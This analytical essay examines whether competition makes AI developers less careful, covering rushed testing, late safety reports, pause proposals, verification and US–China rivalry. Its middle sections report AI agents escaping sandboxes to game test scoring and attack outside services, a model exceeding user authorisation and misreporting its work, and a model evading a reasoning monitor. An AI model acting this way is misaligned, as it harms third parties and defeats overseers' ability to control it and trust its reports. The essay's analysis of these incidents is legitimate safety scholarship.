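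A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster.

Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the change, since a program can put thousands of known questions to a model in a day. But testers also need time to find dangers that nobody has written a question for, and automation helps less with that. People familiar with the o3 tests blamed the pressure to stay ahead of rivals. In both cases, the evidence that competition played a part comes mainly from unnamed staff and the timing of the release, which makes it likely but doesn't prove it.

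Two cases from 5 February 2026 are easier to document because the companies described them in their own reports. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that day, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, "under time pressure", had used the model to repair the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged the danger that a model with its own aims could tamper with its tests in this way.

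GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the protections against misbehaving models that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those protections were necessary only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The near-simultaneous releases suggest that each company was watching the other. Still, Anthropic may have relied on Opus 4.6 because it was the best model available for programming, and OpenAI may have sincerely believed that its framework didn't require the protections for GPT-5.3-Codex.

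### Late safety documents

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which describes the model's tests and risks, until 16 April. Google and other developers had promised governments they would publish such information for important new models. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

If Google ran the tests before releasing the model, it delayed only the publication of the results. Competition probably contributed to the delay, since Google was trying to regain the technical lead and the early release put its model at the top of the rankings. Calling the model "experimental" also made it easier for the company to release it before publishing the documentation. There was no legal deadline for publication, so Google faced few consequences other than criticism.

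xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report for it only in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, which is one way in which a rival can push for more care. Grok 4 is weak evidence about competition, however. xAI also does poorly in independent safety grades, so it may simply have given safety a low priority.

Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a safety report no later than the day they release a new frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the same day as the model. Competition was at least as intense that month as when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company can therefore meet a disclosure deadline during a race if its competitors face the same rule, though a report published on time may still describe rushed tests.

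### Did haste cause the break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated software environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents found a software flaw, escaped and attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The agents also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

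Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards because it expected the sandbox to contain the models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and its most advanced training runs, so it did not monitor every test or training job where a model could use tools. OpenAI conceded in its incident report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

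These failures look like errors of judgement, but haste may have contributed to them. A company in less of a hurry might have tested its sandbox more thoroughly or waited until its monitoring covered everything. The break-in did not result from a rushed product launch, however. OpenAI (2026) said that the one unreleased model involved was a research prototype never meant for customers.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar accidents, in which its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* links to a report that traces such configuration errors at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one testing company, Irregular. A supplier's mistake could therefore explain why several rivals had similar accidents. But their models had also become much better at hacking, and none of the companies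 had prepared its tests for that. Competition may have made this worse by encouraging them to improve the models faster than the tests.

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in the following months.

| OpenAI's decision | What it affected | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| First pause after the break-in | Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | After two weeks |
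| Longer hold on the largest training run | Reinforcement learning for future versions of Astra | 28 August |
| Pause after a second escape on 20 September | Training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October |
| Cancelled release in late September | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |

In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Developers also give models tools and let them act during this training, so it needs a secure environment. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

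Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

A developer that cared only about speed would have avoided these delays where it could. But the pauses came after serious accidents, when carrying on could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. Anthropic's pause also meant OpenAI had less to lose by stopping. These events are good evidence that competition does not always keep developers from slowing down, but weaker evidence that a company would pause over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

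The results of the first pause were mixed. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident. The test gives a model very hard hacking tasks, and the model could cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off. A developer can train a model out of one kind of misbehaviour while a closely related kind remains.

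The second escape came less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its large training run. An internal research model got out of its sandbox by exploiting a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's new monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about two and a half hours.

### Training without the internet

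When OpenAI restarted its frontier training in October, it cut the models off from the live internet. It now trains them on stored copies of websites and in simulated online environments, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI had kept a few connections after the July break-in for tasks such as recording results and checking users' identities. It then set AI agents to look for ways out and found flaws in "almost every one of these services", Business Standard reports. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more flaws, and that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

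Critics had been calling for this kind of isolation for some time. An OpenAI security engineer cited by InfoCom said in September that it was difficult because training depends on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers constantly build and change the training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that cutting data centres off completely could mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit justified such a burden for one company acting alone.

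OpenAI found a less burdensome solution than the one Adler described, but his point about acting alone still applies. A model that practises on old copies of websites may learn less about the live internet, and a rival that kept its models connected could gain an advantage. In this case, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its change. This may have made OpenAI's decision easier, although its own accidents were reason enough to make the change.

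### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release for reasons other than the 20 September escape, which involved a different model. In internal tests, Astra sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised without asking first, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

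Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions. A persistent agent completes more tasks and so scores higher on benchmarks, but it is also more likely to look for a way around a restriction. Pressure to top the rankings therefore gives a developer a reason to accept more of this risk.

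OpenAI did not accept it this time, and the decision is probably the strongest counter-example to the claim that competition always makes developers less careful. The company gave up a flagship release while Anthropic and Google were preparing theirs. But customers would also have disliked an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, so commercial caution is as good an explanation for the decision as concern about catastrophe. OpenAI also kept releasing other models. It published the safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 26 October.

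### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. The next day, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed the changes OpenAI had made since July. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, monitors all internal use that involves tools, and regularly has its strongest models try to escape. The company said these requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

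OpenAI also said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Only seven weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had described them as an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries. The new documents are therefore probably an early version of what those industries call a safety case.

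Most of these changes concern how OpenAI trains and supervises its models, and are weaker evidence of whether it had corrected the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. Because the report compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether the model was better or worse than GPT-6.1 Astra.

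The report also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI made the model refuse more high-risk requests after finding that users could trick it more easily. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting these problems plainly, but thinks similar test scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the models are becoming more capable and the tests less reliable.

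OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release a new flagship in November. Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2 and was about to list its shares. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI may have tolerated a fault under these pressures that it would otherwise have corrected. Or its staff may have judged the fault minor, given the added monitoring and stricter refusals. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know what standard for honest reporting OpenAI had set before the tests, and whether it changed that standard after seeing the results.

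## Can competitors agree to slow down?

By December 2026, the leading American developers had agreed to let outsiders check their safety work, but no agreement limited how fast they could develop new models. Several of their leaders have endorsed pacing, which means slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. A company that broke a pacing agreement could gain on its rivals, and inspectors would struggle to see what happens inside a data centre. Competition law may also forbid such an agreement, and developers in China have not joined one.

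### What did the companies propose and sign?

In July 2026, AI employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, but does not call for an immediate slowdown. By late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an actual slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now he thinks that even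 one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

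Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, International Business Times reports. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public is much weaker than what Amodei proposed, because a company can still use an unreleased model to automate its research, the process he most wants to slow.

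On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own.

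In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

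| Document | Who made a commitment | What they committed to | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nobody | Nothing; it is an appeal to the government | None |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | None |
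| Amodei's second essay, November | Anthropic, in part | First voluntary steps towards his proposed law | Proposed for the law |

### What had the companies done by December?

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October it announced that six employees of the evaluator METR had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined deletions. METR may object to these in public without revealing the deleted information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

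Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

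Amodei compares the arrangement with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks that comparison counts against Anthropic, since large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would still rather have six than none.

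In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Outsiders could not have made this estimate alone, because it used models the company had not released. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, and an agreement to limit research would depend on knowing that split.

The accord has moved more slowly. On 3 December, the six companies met government officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). More than two months after the signing, the companies were still setting deadlines for the basic parts of the accord. Meanwhile,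 they had kept releasing models, including three American flagships within ten days in November.

### The gain from breaking an agreement

Three developers that agreed to slow down would all be safer if everyone kept the agreement, but each could improve its own position by secretly going faster. In Gan's model, each of three tied laboratories has a one in three chance of winning the main commercial prize, while one that gets a year ahead of the other two has a 55% chance.

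A laboratory that slows down alone would reduce the danger, but much less than a rule that applies to every laboratory. The table gives Gan's results for limits on the share of computing power that laboratories use to make their models more capable. With no limit, each of the three laboratories uses 50% of its computing power for this purpose, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' share if only one laboratory accepts the limit | Chance of catastrophe, one laboratory | Chance of catastrophe, all three |
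|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, restraint by one of the three laboratories achieves 27% to 30% of what the common rule would, slightly less than a one-third share. The rivals slow down somewhat in these cases. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, they might respond to a modest cut by speeding up.

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because it does not limit how fast the laboratories go. Making its four layers compulsory, a possibility the text mentions, would not change this. If the audits made safety research more productive, the laboratories would speed up, losing 26% to 34% of the benefit. But Gan does not model how well the monitoring works. An auditor who found a badly isolated test environment could prevent another accident like the one at Hugging Face, however fast the laboratories were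 going.

### Could anyone check?

To enforce a limit on the pace of AI research, inspectors need something to measure, and computing power is the obvious choice because chips are expensive and large data centres are hard to hide. But companies use the same chips for research and for answering customers' queries, so neither the number of chips nor the electricity bill shows how much research is going on.

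Gan's common rule would require very precise inspection because it allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. A company that secretly used 5% would have more than 80 times the permitted amount. Under Gan's assumptions, it would do research about nine times as fast, even though about 95% of its chips were being used as declared.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one method of inspection in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips training a model would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training data and the program. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training and check the results against the stored fingerprints. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that a developer could not train a model on undeclared machines.

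This would work best for a few very large training runs. But research also involves many small experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. A company could split forbidden work into pieces that each looked harmless. It could also make faster progress on the same chips by finding a better model design, and METR's access at Anthropic does not cover model design.

Evaluators inside a company could instead test each new internal model and measure how quickly the scores rise. This would detect progress from any source, including better designs, but only if the company showed them every model. Rivals would also have to learn the results quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can restrain one another by threatening to speed up if a rival does, but the threat fails if a rival can build a large secret lead before anyone reacts. A yearly safety report would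 be too slow when a company replaces its flagship model every ten weeks.

### Would a pact be a cartel?

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan cites guidance from the Justice Department that applies this more lenient test to qualifying joint ventures and work on common standards. A shared method for testing models would probably pass. An agreement to delay better models is riskier, because customers would lose products that competition would have given them.

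The US government has previously sued companies for agreeing to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting to breaking the law. The carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that made their product less harmful, while AI developers would be delaying a potentially harmful product. That difference would help the developers in court, but a judge would still consider who gained from the delay.

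The AI companies might gain a good deal from slowing down. International Business Times reports that critics called their informal agreement a cartel, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. A slower race would let each developer earn money from a model for longer and spend less on replacing it. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related warning that government intervention could mainly protect existing firms and their profits. None of this proves that the safety concern is insincere, since a company can believe in a danger and also profit from the remedy.

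Gan distinguishes limits on research from agreements on prices or output. In his model, a limit on research moves computing power to customers, who get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. The accord would look less like a cartel if companies remained free to undercut each other and newcomers could join on equal terms. But Gan does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless, and he cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise legal concerns.

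A government can avoid most of this problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A law could also cover developers that have not signed an agreement. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, and no European or Chinese developer signed it either. But American law could not easily stop a Chinese company from training a model in China for use there.

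### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are about eight points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. If American developers halved their pace for a year while Chinese developers kept improving by 14 points a year, the gap would shrink to one point. The United States would then have little time to repair its own networks before China had an equally capable hacking model. If progress was about to accelerate, even a short Chinese lead might be hard to reverse, and the Chinese government could use the technology for surveillance and military power. An American slowdown would also not reduce the danger from a careless Chinese developer.

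Opponents of a slowdown cite Chinese companies' own plans. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, pointed to a roadmap towards superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports.

Amodei accepts much of this argument. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how he wants to slow down while keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protecting models against theft, and restricting distillation. He hopes to gain a year or two, but these restrictions may not give him that much time, because at the usual rate of progress an eight-point lead equals only about seven months. American developers could slow down that much and keep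 their lead only if the restrictions also slowed China considerably, or if China agreed to slow down too.

However, the calculation above probably exaggerates how quickly China would catch up. Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, so part of their progress would slow when the Americans did. No one will know how large that part is unless the leaders slow down.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and leave safety researchers too little time to do useful work. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the expected benefits of racing with much less risk.

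Their doubt about domination is well founded as long as nuclear weapons can survive a first strike. But a government may race for much less than domination, and many officials would be satisfied with a lasting advantage in espionage or cyber operations. The argument for cooperation also depends on verification, which nobody has yet shown to work for AI at the necessary scale.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence for the race Americans describe, in which China is making a national effort to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. He warns that talk of a race can bring one about, because each government prepares for the rival it imagines. Wu's roadmap weakens his claim about China a little, but it is a company's plan, and China's government may have other priorities, such as using AI in factories.

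China could take the lead without trying to win a race, though. If its companies kept working at their present pace to serve their customers, they would overtake American developers who had slowed down enough. American policymakers therefore need to know what Chinese developers would do during an American slowdown, which they can only partly infer from those developers' current intentions.

### When would rival states stop?

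*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* considers two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing removes the danger from a state's own work but makes it more likely to lose. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far apart the states are, how much better it is to win than to lose, how certain they are that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a safe victory. It can take four forms:

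- Both pause, because a catastrophe would cost more than either could gain by racing.
- Both race, usually when they are nearly level and each fears defeat more than catastrophe.
- Both would rather pause together than race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other.
- The leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the follower races to overtake it.

A simplified example shows why the severity of a catastrophe matters. Suppose that two states are evenly matched, that a safe win is worth 1 to each, and that losing is worth 0. If both pause, each still has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. If only one pauses, the other faces a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins. Racing is therefore worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe. A state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning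 is good. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall to about 1.3. A smaller advantage from winning makes a pause easier, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt about domination is also relevant here.

But if a state expects its rival to race, the severity of a catastrophe makes no difference to its choice in this example. The danger is 15% whether one state races or both do, and a state that races at least has a chance of winning. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect, because the same expected loss appears on both sides of the decision and cancels out. In Tan's model, this creates a "suicide region", where each player rushes to deploy AGI before the other even though the expected result is worse than if neither did. A greater catastrophe makes the region larger, because there are more situations in which both players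 would do better to hold back, but they still go ahead.

The two models give different results mainly because they start at different moments. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that waiting will not make the rival stop. In the model of a pause, each state can expect the other to hold back. If one government's pause could persuade the other to pause, the harm from a catastrophe would again affect the decision. Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, which overstates what winning has been worth so far.

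Public opinion may be moving towards a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but it concedes that states still seem to have limited room for an agreement. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The poll is also weak evidence of what China's leaders fear, since it covers only Americans.

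Tan expects that even a serious accident would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. The break-in at Hugging Face only partly supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work afterward, and Amodei cited the break-in as a reason to slow the whole industry. But the companies soon resumed the work, and no government imposed a limit.

Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for both players' combined losses. The other is to share the prize, so that coming second is less bad. Liability could influence a company, but no court could collect such a sum from the United States or China, and the courts might not survive the worst catastrophe. Sharing the prize seems more practical between states. They could promise each other access to the medicines and other inventions that advanced AI produced,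 though each would have to trust the other to keep its promise if it won.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the Trump administration announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

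Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may develop, but the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. The talks could also help each government judge whether the other would match a pause, and the models of rival states depend on that judgment.

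The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit long-range nuclear missiles until 1972. By then each could count the other's missile silos from space, but satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing.
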